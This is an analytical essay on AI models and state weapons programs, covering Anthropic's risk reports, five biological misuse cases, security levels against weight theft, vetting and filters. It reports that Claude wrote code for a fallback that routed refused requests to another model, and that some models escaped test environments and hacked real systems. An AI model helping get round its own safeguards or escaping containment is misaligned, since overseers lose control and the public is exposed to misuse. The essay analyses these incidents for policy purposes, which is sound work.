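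Anthropic's own data give this complaint some support. In another version of the contest, Anthropic gave the models 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded attempts by an older model to learn from, and Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. The graded attempts may account for much of the gain, so the result doesn't show what a larger budget alone would do. Still, a state program would almost certainly spend more than $50, and it could also keep the results of its own earlier attempts.

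MCNAIR's most serious concern is still the lack of an outside check with access to private evidence, like SecureBio's review of a recent Risk Report. SecureBio has relevant expertise but isn't a complete outsider, because it helped build several of the tests Anthropic uses for known weapons.

An outside assessor can see private evidence and still disagree with the company. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined a different part of the February report, which didn't concern weapons. METR received non-public material from Anthropic and decided that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

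Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the company's directors, can now demand an outside audit of the Risk Reports. According to The Next Web, the trust had not done so for the August report. That report still moderately reassured thezvi, who had expected mistakes at least as bad as the ones Anthropic described and hadn't expected the company to admit to all of them.

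### Comparing OpenAI and Google DeepMind

A model's rating under one company's policy can't easily be applied to another's. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 materially increases an expert team's chances of success. That comes close to OpenAI's "Critical" level, especially if enabling an expert to develop a novel threat includes making success more likely. It would probably meet Microsoft's "Critical" level, which requires only meaningful help. Mythos 5 could therefore be below the top tier in Anthropic's policy and at or near it in the other two.

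The companies' evidence also differs. Epoch AI found that question sets a computer can grade made up about 40% of the biological tests in Anthropic's model cards, 50% in OpenAI's and 80% in Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI points out that only these tests have scores that are easy to compare between companies and over time.

A high score can still mislead at the top tier. In February, Opus 4.6 scored more than four times as high as people with PhDs on the creative biology questions, but the experts who spent two days with it found that it offered few new ideas. A company that relied mainly on question sets could have taken the score as proof that the model had crossed a threshold, or dismissed the score because it had nothing better to check it against.

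## Have state-linked users turned to AI for weapons-relevant research?

Tests of what a model might do for a weapons program don't show whether any program wants the help. The best public evidence on that is in Anthropic's threat intelligence report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 10, 2026). Five of its case studies describe scientists, most of them with apparent ties to a government, who used Claude for biological research that could contribute to weapons. Anthropic could not establish that any of them worked for a weapons program, and outside experts disagree about how to interpret the cases.

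### The five biological cases

Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries. It described them as working scientists and said it was not claiming they intended harm. All had bypassed its block on users in certain regions, directly or through a reseller.

| Work | Affiliation, as far as disclosed | Model | What Claude did | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
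| **Gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus** | Apparently civilian researchers, with the work planned at a military research institute | Not given | Refused to help with a grant application; later edited research outputs | Banned the accounts and told authorities and other AI companies |
| **How bird flu adapts to mammals** | A "credible institutional context" in a blocked region | Sonnet 4, then Haiku 4.5 | Helped with study design, data analysis and editing over several weeks | Banned the user; its filters had already kept this work off stronger models |
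| **Immune evasion in the virus family that includes smallpox and mpox** | A state-associated infectious disease laboratory | Opus 5 | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Banned the account; its filters had not blocked the work |
| **A catalog of animal venoms, with medicines as the stated goal** | A state-supported research program | Not given | Helped build the catalog and software for improving the molecules | Banned the account in May 2026 |
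| **Computer redesign of toxins** | A national public research program | Not given | Helped with the research and with quarterly progress reports | Banned the accounts in May 2026 |

Gain-of-function research alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. Scientists do it to prepare vaccines and to recognize dangerous natural strains early, but it can also make a virus more harmful.

The chikungunya case is the most detailed. After a filter blocked the grant application in May 2026, Anthropic's investigators traced it to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists at civilian or military institutions. Because customers disliked refusals, the platform's developer had built a fallback that sent sensitive requests to a competitor's model. Claude wrote much of the later code for the fallback because the developer presented it as a fix for excessive refusals.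 Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic did not disclose which other model received the requests or whether it answered them.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and an unspecified number had notable potential for both peaceful and military use. Anthropic reported no similar search of American or European institutions, though military laboratories there also study dangerous viruses, so the count can't show that the blocked countries do an unusual amount of this work.

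Some press accounts made the findings seem more certain or more sinister than they were. McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, described all 35 efforts as potentially concerning. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* put the biological cases and some Iran-linked ones in the same headline, although Anthropic had linked no country to the biological work. Gounder described the project on smallpox-family viruses as an attempt to help them evade immune defenses. Anthropic said the project explicitly focused on weakening the viruses, but it worried that the same knowledge could be used to do the opposite.

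### What Anthropic saw and what it inferred

Anthropic could see conversations, account details, network routes and the documents that users shared with Claude. For example, it saw that the scientist redesigning toxins asked Claude to describe them vaguely in the progress reports, but it did not see why.

Several of its other conclusions relied on indirect evidence. It inferred from labels on genetic data that the bird flu researcher's group probably had virus samples, and from the chikungunya group's later documents that the research had gone beyond a funding proposal. For the venom project, it cited international assessments that raised concerns about the same class of toxins in the same location. Those assessments justify a closer look, but they concern a government's conduct and can't establish what one scientist was doing.

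In the bird flu case, Anthropic wrote that all its evidence pointed to a research plan in its very early phases, but then treated the case as a sign of active laboratory programs that develop dangerous materials. Both could be true if the laboratory was doing earlier work while the scientist planned the next project. The published evidence for the plan is much stronger than the evidence for an active program.

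Anthropic argues that openly malicious actors are usually unsophisticated, because skilled ones maintain "plausible deniability". It cites Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's nominally civilian weapons organization, where most researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Ken Alibek described scientists who learned the real purpose only after they were promoted to the inner circle. If this is right, a scientist in a weapons program could sincerely tell Claude that he was working on a vaccine.

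This is a fair historical point, but it makes suspicion almost impossible to disprove, because an innocent-looking project could belong to either an ordinary laboratory or a well-hidden weapons program. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, was more careful. He told The New York Times that the company didn't know whether the chikungunya research "was meant to be weaponised", though he found it concerning that a military institution was doing it.

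Outsiders also have to rely on Anthropic for nearly all the facts. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* reports that the company was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, which gave it a commercial interest in looking vigilant. But Anthropic also published several embarrassing details, such as the fact that Claude helped write the code that evaded its own refusals.

### Were these weapons developers?

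Andrew Weber's phrase "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" implies that he thinks state-linked users have turned to AI for weapons-relevant research. Weber, who was the Pentagon's assistant secretary for nuclear, chemical and biological defense under President Obama, read the report before its release. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly directed the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, also read it in advance. She thought the findings supported concerns that bad actors were covertly trying to use AI to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens.

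Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that it would be a leap to treat the cases as evidence of a secret weapons program. All the pathogens in the report occur naturally somewhere and threaten public health, he said, so studying them isn't suspicious in itself. A military affiliation isn't suspicious either, since the US military sponsors research on diseases that could affect its troops. Gounder adds that a new biodefense agreement could shift as much as $2 billion from the National Institutes of Health to the Pentagon. If it does, some American research that now looks civilian may soon have a military sponsor.

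Koblentz's argument about natural diseases works better for the virus cases than for the venom and toxin projects, where scientists were designing altered molecules. But many medicines come from toxins, and the stated aims of both projects were largely therapeutic.

The 1972 treaty on biological weapons doesn't offer an easy test either, because it prohibits biological agents and toxins according to their purpose and allows governments to keep them for protective and other peaceful uses. Two laboratories could therefore run the same experiment, one legally and the other illegally. Governments exploit this ambiguity when they accuse each other. In 2023, the Pentagon raised concerns about toxin research at Chinese military medical institutions, and a Chinese spokesman replied that the United States conducts more "biomilitary activities" than any other country (Republic World's *China hits back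 at US, calls it most active country*).

Koblentz would look at a researcher's publications, the institution's connections, the source of funding, and other evidence that the country has an active weapons program. Independent biologists can't make most of these checks because Anthropic withheld the names. Withholding them was probably still right, since publishing them could have endangered scientists who had only broken a company's terms of service.

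Koblentz accepts that users' efforts to hide can be a sign of a weapons program, but says they could also reflect scientists' desire to use the best available tools. An anonymous biosecurity expert quoted by Gounder likewise thinks the cases could involve legitimate researchers getting around regional blocks.

Evading the block is very weak evidence that a project is weapons work. Suppose 100 state-linked projects in a blocked region use Claude, and 5 of them are weapons work. All 100 must have evaded the block to use Claude, so learning that a project evaded it leaves the chance that it is weapons work at 5%.

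A request to keep the agents' identities vague is more informative. If half of the weapons projects and a tenth of the others made such a request, that would be 2.5 weapons projects and 9.5 ordinary ones on average. The chance that a project making the request was a weapons project would rise to about 21%. These numbers are invented, and an ordinary scientist might ask for vagueness to protect unpublished results. But the example shows that a detail can justify an investigation even when the innocent explanation is still more likely.

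The public evidence therefore supports half of Weber's description. "State-sponsored" fits at least four of the five cases, but "biological weapons developers" is a stronger claim than Anthropic made. The company clarified that it had found no concrete instance of a scientist trying to use its technology for nefarious purposes, according to an NBC News report quoted by Common Dreams. Weber also argued that Russia, China and North Korea are still developing prohibited weapons, but even if they are, each presumably employs far more ordinary biologists than weapons scientists.

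### Espionage and missiles are easier to recognize

Anthropic had much less doubt about the cyber espionage campaign it disclosed in November 2025, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude for most of the hands-on work of attacking about thirty organizations, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic writes in the 2026 report that every class of attacker it investigated has since adopted this approach.

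A campaign to secretly copy a foreign ministry's email is hard to mistake for legitimate work such as vaccine research. Hackers also leave more clues to their identity than biology researchers do. In a 2026 case, Anthropic linked a Russian-speaking operator to a known espionage group partly because his methods and targets matched the group's. He had targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. In biology, there may be no victim until somebody uses a weapon, and a defensive laboratory and an offensive one might ask Claude the same questions for years.

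The report's cases on conventional weapons also leave little doubt about the users' purpose. A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers to work on guided rockets and missiles. The New York Times identifies the group from the context as the Houthi movement, which Iran supports. The group test-fired a rocket, which apparently failed, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. A China-based researcher with links to the Chinese military's Academy of Military Sciences built targeting software with Claude, and at one point changed the default scenario to a set of targets in Taiwan.

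These are the clearest public examples of state or state-like groups using a leading AI model for weapons. Claude saved the groups time and did work that software engineers would otherwise have done. But software engineers are not rare, and Anthropic notes that the users already had weapons expertise. The Yemeni group apparently still had no working guided rocket. Neither of Anthropic's weapons thresholds covers conventional arms, so even decisive help would not have counted towards them.

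### Replies and other disclosures

Anthropic named no country, so no government had a specific biological accusation to answer. CNN asked the Chinese authorities for comment, but its article connects the request to cases of surveillance and of Chinese AI companies secretly rerouting users' questions to Claude. On September 14, China's foreign ministry criticized "fearmongering" in response to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that called for keeping restrictions on chip sales to China (The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026)). This exchange is not evidence of what the five scientists were doing.

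To Anthropic's knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence that users might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons. Anthropic cites disclosures by OpenAI and Google, but those concern illicit distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on large numbers of another model's answers. Three US agencies also accused Chinese developers of illicit distillation in September.

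Distillation still matters to a weapons program. Anthropic found that a copied model can gain dangerous biological abilities even when the harvested answers contain little biology, and the copy doesn't inherit the original's safeguards. A scientist in a state laboratory might then get similar help from a domestic model without leaving a record at an American company. The September cases include only Claude users whom Anthropic noticed.

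### How close did the users and the help come to the thresholds?

The five users only partly fit CBRN-4's "moderately resourced state program". They had scientific training, and several had access to facilities that a private group would struggle to obtain. One grant application described high-containment laboratories. But Anthropic published no budgets or staff numbers, and each case concerns a single researcher or project. Two of the five were identified through grant applications, which ordinary scientists use to fund their work, although a weapons program with a civilian cover might use them too.

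These users look more like the "well-resourced team" of the 2026 threshold, with a government providing the laboratory. That threshold depends on whether a model replaces a world-leading specialist, and Anthropic doesn't report that any of them lacked such a specialist.

Much of the help was a convenience. Anthropic judged the uplift in the bird flu case to be limited and mainly clerical, and in the chikungunya case, Claude's only help that got through was editing. Claude also helped write a grant application in an hour. If that would otherwise take three weeks and the research itself takes three years, the project finishes only about 2% sooner. But Claude also supplied the application's central hypothesis and experimental design. If those were better than the scientist's own ideas, the help was worth far more than the three weeks saved, but Anthropic doesn't say whether an expert assessed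 them.

None of the biological cases involved the Mythos-class models that Anthropic thinks can significantly help expert teams, so the modest help in these cases is poor evidence of what the same scientists could do with a stronger model. The cases are better evidence of demand, because people in state institutions made some effort to use Claude.

Claude probably gave its most substantial research help in the venom and toxin projects, where Anthropic's filters hardly interfered. Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons, whereas these users were trained scientists working on new molecules. Filters built for the lower threshold can hold back experts who ask about known dangers, as they did with bird flu, but they offer little protection against the novel work the upper threshold is meant to cover.

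Even a great deal of help with these toxins might never count towards CB-2, Anthropic's upper threshold. The toxins don't spread from person to person, so a weapon made from one would be very unlikely to cause harm on the scale of COVID-19, which the threshold requires. Some governments may want smaller weapons, as South Africa's did when it developed poisons for assassinations. An AI model could help such a program succeed and still be well below the threshold.

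## What protections do state-level actors call for?

A state's scientists can use a company's model through an account, as customers do, or its spies can steal the weights and run the model on the state's own computers. Filters, monitoring and bans restrain account users, but the company applies them on its own servers, so they don't affect a stolen copy. Preventing theft takes different measures, such as isolated computers and strict limits on which employees can access the weights.

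For its upper weapons threshold, Anthropic plans to extend its filters to more subjects. It has not committed to security that would stop a determined state from stealing the weights, although it recommends roughly that level of protection for the whole industry.

### What ASL-3 covers

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the two parts of ASL-3, a deployment standard against misuse and a security standard against theft. Under the deployment standard, separate language models read each conversation as it happens and block a narrow range of harmful information, at first only about biological weapons. Slower systems check conversations afterwards, and outsiders can earn rewards for reporting jailbreaks.

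Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Copying out a two-terabyte model, for example, would take a little over two days at 10 megabytes a second but 23 days at 1 megabyte a second, which would give the security team much longer to notice.

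Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is mainly meant for non-state attackers. It covers states only if they use broad techniques that don't target Anthropic in particular. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic widened the exclusion for insiders. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy excludes every employee working for a foreign state and every "sophisticated" insider.

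Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as someone who can already access the systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. An ordinary engineer with the right permissions would qualify, so the standard doesn't cover model theft by the employees best placed to commit it. The rule requiring a second person's approval should still hinder them, but Anthropic didn't claim it would be enough.

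### Does Anthropic's reason hold for a state program?

Anthropic excluded these insiders because the novice threat depends more on jailbreaks than on theft. Suppose one user in 100,000 wants to build a weapon. A jailbreak that spreads to a million users would reach ten such people, while an employee who steals a copy of the model for one group would reach only that group.

Even for novices, this assumes that the thief keeps the copy private. If he published it, anyone with suitable hardware could run the model without filters. The hardware for a large model is expensive, which would still exclude many novices. Anthropic doesn't mention the possibility of publication in its explanation.

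The reasoning fails for a state program, because one stolen copy of the model can serve everyone in it. A program with 200 staff, about the size of South Africa's, could use the copy for years without Anthropic having any record of it. The program could also train the model further on its own secret files. Anthropic could not ban the users or correct a weakness in the stolen copy. It acknowledges in a footnote that safeguards are probably easy to remove once somebody has the weights.

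Anthropic's standard excluded states that target the company because Anthropic expected its model to give them no meaningful help. That expectation was plausible for Claude Opus 4, but it conflicts with Anthropic's June 2026 findings on Mythos 5. Neither reason for the exclusions therefore applies to a state that steals Mythos 5. Anthropic had replaced version 2.2 by June 2026, so it broke no rule in force, but it has not published a new justification for a standard that excludes such states.

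### What became of ASL-4

Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4, which should have closed this gap. The company promised details of ASL-4 "in a future update". The clearest hint appeared under the policy's thresholds for AI research, where Anthropic wrote that ASL-4 security would protect against theft by state-level adversaries.

Version 2.2 required Anthropic to supply the missing details before training or deploying a model that reached the CBRN-4 threshold. Anthropic retired the threshold without finding that any model had reached it, so it never had to supply them.

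In announcing its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic explained that it had deliberately left the higher AI Safety Levels (ASLs) vague because the models that would need them were several generations away. It had also hoped that governments would help by the time those models arrived, since one company would probably find it difficult or impossible to make a model robust against misuse by states, but that help had been slow to come. Anthropic says it could have defined ASL-4 so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

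Anthropic still uses the term ASL-3 for protections it already has. For future models, it now describes the argument a developer should be able to make and the actors that argument should cover, because it found fixed lists of controls "overly rigid". This lets a company adopt a better control that nobody had thought of when it wrote the policy. But an auditor would find it much harder to judge whether an argument is "strong" than to check whether two people must approve access to the weights. Anthropic concedes that companies may disagree about what counts as a good risk assessment, and would prefer third parties to decide.

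The change may have made Anthropic's judgments about thresholds more honest. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund report the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, since doing so would trigger very burdensome protections or even a pause. Crossing CB-2 is now less burdensome, but some of that incentive remains because Anthropic would have to discuss in its Risk Reports whether it met its own recommendations for such a model.

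### What SL3, SL4 and SL5 mean

On RAND's scale, a company at SL4 should be able to withstand the attackers in OC4.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Relation to Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| **SL3** | Leading criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organizations and industrial spies | Closest to the attackers that ASL-3 covers |
| **SL4** | Many foreign intelligence agencies, spending up to $10 million on an operation | Roughly the recommended level for CB-2 |
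| **SL5** | The most capable states' top-priority operations, with up to $1 billion each | No explicit recommendation |

Williams and Freund describe SL4 as protection against theft by "state-level adversaries". This holds for most states and most operations, but SL4 doesn't include protection against a top-priority operation by one of the strongest states. In a 2024 passage that Anthropic quotes, RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

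Anthropic recommends SL4, but it also says the level should depend on the strongest plausible attackers who are not "bound by a credible governance regime" that enforces the recommendations. No such regime binds China or Russia, so the recommendation, read literally, might already call for more than SL4. RAND considered security above SL4 out of reach for a company acting alone.

### The plan and the recommendation

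For CB-2, Anthropic's own plan in the July 2026 policy differs considerably from what it recommends to the whole industry.

| | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| **Misuse by users** | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, over more kinds of use | Even well-resourced and well-staffed groups can't reliably jailbreak the model |
| **Theft of weights** | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | The same groups are unlikely to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights, which probably takes about SL4 |
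| **Standard of proof** | No separate standard at this threshold | A strong argument that attackers won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm |
| **Help for governments** | Identify the most worrying threats and recommend ways to detect and respond to them early | None listed |

The plan would improve the filters by covering more subjects, which would address part of the weakness that the state-linked venom and toxin projects exposed.

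The plan for theft adds nothing specific. The wording "at least as strong" allows Anthropic to do more, and the company has separate projects to develop better security, but the minimum is still a standard that does not cover targeted attacks by states.

Anthropic promises that if all competitors with "highly capable" models can argue strongly that they have contained catastrophic risk, it will delay its own highly capable models until it can do the same. It makes a similar promise for when it has a significant lead. But a model counts as highly capable only if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research, so a model that crossed only CB-2 wouldn't trigger either promise, even if every other company had reached SL4.

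A weaker promise would still apply, under which Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match a competitor that adopts a much better protection, if Anthropic could copy it at similar or lower cost. Anthropic won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

### Is collective action a good reason for the gap?

Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. It says that if it paused to strengthen its protections while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

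The argument applies to theft as well as to pauses. The table covers a hypothetical case in which five companies have equally capable models and a state tries to steal each one. The percentages are invented, and the table assumes that the attempts succeed or fail independently.

| Invented case | Chance that the state gets at least one model in a year |
|---|---|
| **Five companies, each with a 20% chance of theft** | 67% |
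| **One company cuts its chance to 2%** | 60% |
| **All five cut their chance to 2%** | 10% |
| **Only one company has such a model, with a 20% chance of theft** | 20% |
| **That company cuts its chance to 2%** | 2% |

Heavy spending on security by one company might barely reduce the danger if its competitors have equally capable models, but would remove nine tenths of it if no other company has such a model. The collective-action argument is therefore weakest for a company in the lead, whose weights are also the most attractive to steal. Anthropic accepts this reasoning for automated research in its promise about having a lead, and the same reasoning seems to apply to novel weapons.

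Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first, but came to think that admitting the constraints was better than leaving in place promises Anthropic wouldn't keep. They accept that the collective-action problem is real, and argue that Anthropic should therefore push harder for regulation. They also think it could have made more unconditional promises, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, without giving up much. They fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

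The commentator Zvi is harsher, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. The promises were always partly conditional, because the old policy had an exception for competitors with weaker safeguards. But Williams and Freund note that many readers took the commitment to pause as binding and that Anthropic didn't correct them.

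Dario Amodei has answered similar criticism by pointing to costly choices Anthropic has made. Zvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, lists among them its aggressive biology filters, the delay of Mythos and its support for export controls. These are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue for safety, but they don't show that it would delay a model specifically to reach SL4.

The company has become more active on regulation. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it proposed federal rules, including security requirements for model weights and the authority to block risky models. A legal requirement would address the collective-action problem for American companies, because none could gain from weaker security, but it would not bind developers abroad.

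### How secure are developers in late 2026?

Outsiders know little about how secure AI companies currently are. No developer appears to have published an independent rating of its current security on RAND's scale. A forum post, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, puts most AI companies at SL2 or SL3 and estimates that reaching SL5 could take five years of research and massive investment. The post is undated, so it is at best a starting point for judging their security in late 2026.

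In June 2026, Anthropic conceded that a determined, highly capable state might well obtain Mythos 5. This roughly amounts to admitting that Anthropic's security fell short of SL5, and perhaps of SL4.

On November 30, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had postponed training its next frontier model from November to January, partly to protect its weights better. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, is replacing outside software with its own, and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay.

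Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, a number that Amodei considers typical of what AI tools are finding across the industry. Fixing them presumably made theft harder, but the count doesn't show how many were serious or how many remain. If the number is typical, other developers probably had thousands of similar weaknesses.

Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, also reports that models from several companies escaped their test environments during the summer and in some cases hacked into real systems. Containing a model during a test is a different problem from keeping spies out of a company, but both depend on controlling what can leave a network, so the escapes raise some concern about defenses against spies too.

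Johnson also reports that outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, now have "employee-like access" to Anthropic's models. These evaluators could give the public a better idea of the company's security. Their access also means a foreign state has more people it could try to recruit, so Anthropic has to limit and monitor that access as it would for its own staff.

### Can filters and vetting stop a state user?

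A company may have trouble finding out who is behind an account. The simplest way to hide this is to evade a regional block, as the scientists in the September cases did. A state can also create a front company with real employees and a harmless business, which would look much more convincing than a false name.

Nationality is a poor substitute for knowing the user. In mid-2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Such an order shuts out a Canadian vaccine researcher but not an American citizen secretly working for another government.

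Vetting is more precise. Anthropic can exempt an organization from some filters after checking that it is legitimate, has basic security and has followed the usage policy. Anthropic still monitors exempted users and can turn the filters back on. Biologists will need an arrangement like this if the filters become strict enough to hinder a weapons program.

Suppose 2,000 laboratories apply for access and 4 are fronts for state programs. If vetting catches three of the fronts and wrongly rejects a tenth of the honest applicants, about 200 legitimate laboratories lose access and one state program gets in. This would be a good result against novices, because cutting the number of dangerous users by three quarters cuts the danger by about as much. It is less satisfactory against states, because the program that gets in may pose most of the danger. Real vetting would also struggle to recognize fronts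 that are nominally civilian institutes, like those of Biopreparat.

Monitoring after approval is therefore important, but some business customers insist that an AI company keep no record of their conversations ("zero data retention"). *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that combines zero data retention with automated checks for misuse. The system should catch some obvious abuse. But in the September cases, investigators reconstructed projects that had looked innocent for months, which would be harder if the old conversations no longer existed.

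In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks internally at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its reward program combined. It hoped this would eventually help it stay ahead of large state-sponsored teams. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal in October, almost three months early, with an automated system. The company compared the system's results with those of reward programs that tested its biological filters between April and September.

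This is progress, but Anthropic judged the result itself, and beating outside volunteers doesn't show that the filters would withstand a state. Volunteers have a reason to report what they find, while a state team would keep its discoveries secret and might work full time.

### Models outside the company's control

A state can avoid all these protections by using another model. It can train its own or download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights and so can't monitor users or withdraw their access. A government could also order a domestic company to give government weapons scientists an unfiltered version of its model.

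How much this weakens Anthropic's protections depends on how far the alternatives lag behind. According to Mathur, Amodei said in late November 2026 that the gap between American and Chinese models was generally six to twelve months. This gap is between countries, so it is only a rough guide to how far open-weight models lag. Their lag would be longer than the national gap if Chinese companies kept their best models private, and shorter if an American company released a leading model openly.

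Amodei also favors restricting chip sales to China, and a short gap makes restrictions look more urgent. But he runs a company that benefits from seeming far ahead, so it isn't obvious which way his interests would bias the estimate. Anthropic writes in its statement on open-weight models that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier.

If the six-to-twelve-month estimate also holds for biology, a state could have a domestic or downloadable model comparable to Mythos 5 between December 2026 and June 2027. A model's general ability is an imperfect guide to its ability in biology, because its developer may have removed dangerous biology from the training data or trained the model specifically for biological research.

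Strong security would then delay a state's access to each generation of models by less than a year. That is a modest obstacle for a weapons program that needs ten years. The delay matters more if models improve so quickly that last year's model lacks an ability the state needs, such as replacing a leading specialist.

A state might still want to steal a model it could match within a year. Theft would save it the cost of training, and running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one. Export controls on chips therefore hinder a state that trains its own model more than one that steals someone else's.

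Anthropic plans to advise policymakers on early detection and response. This advice could be useful even if all the other protections failed, because a government that notices an outbreak early can limit the harm whichever model the attackers used.
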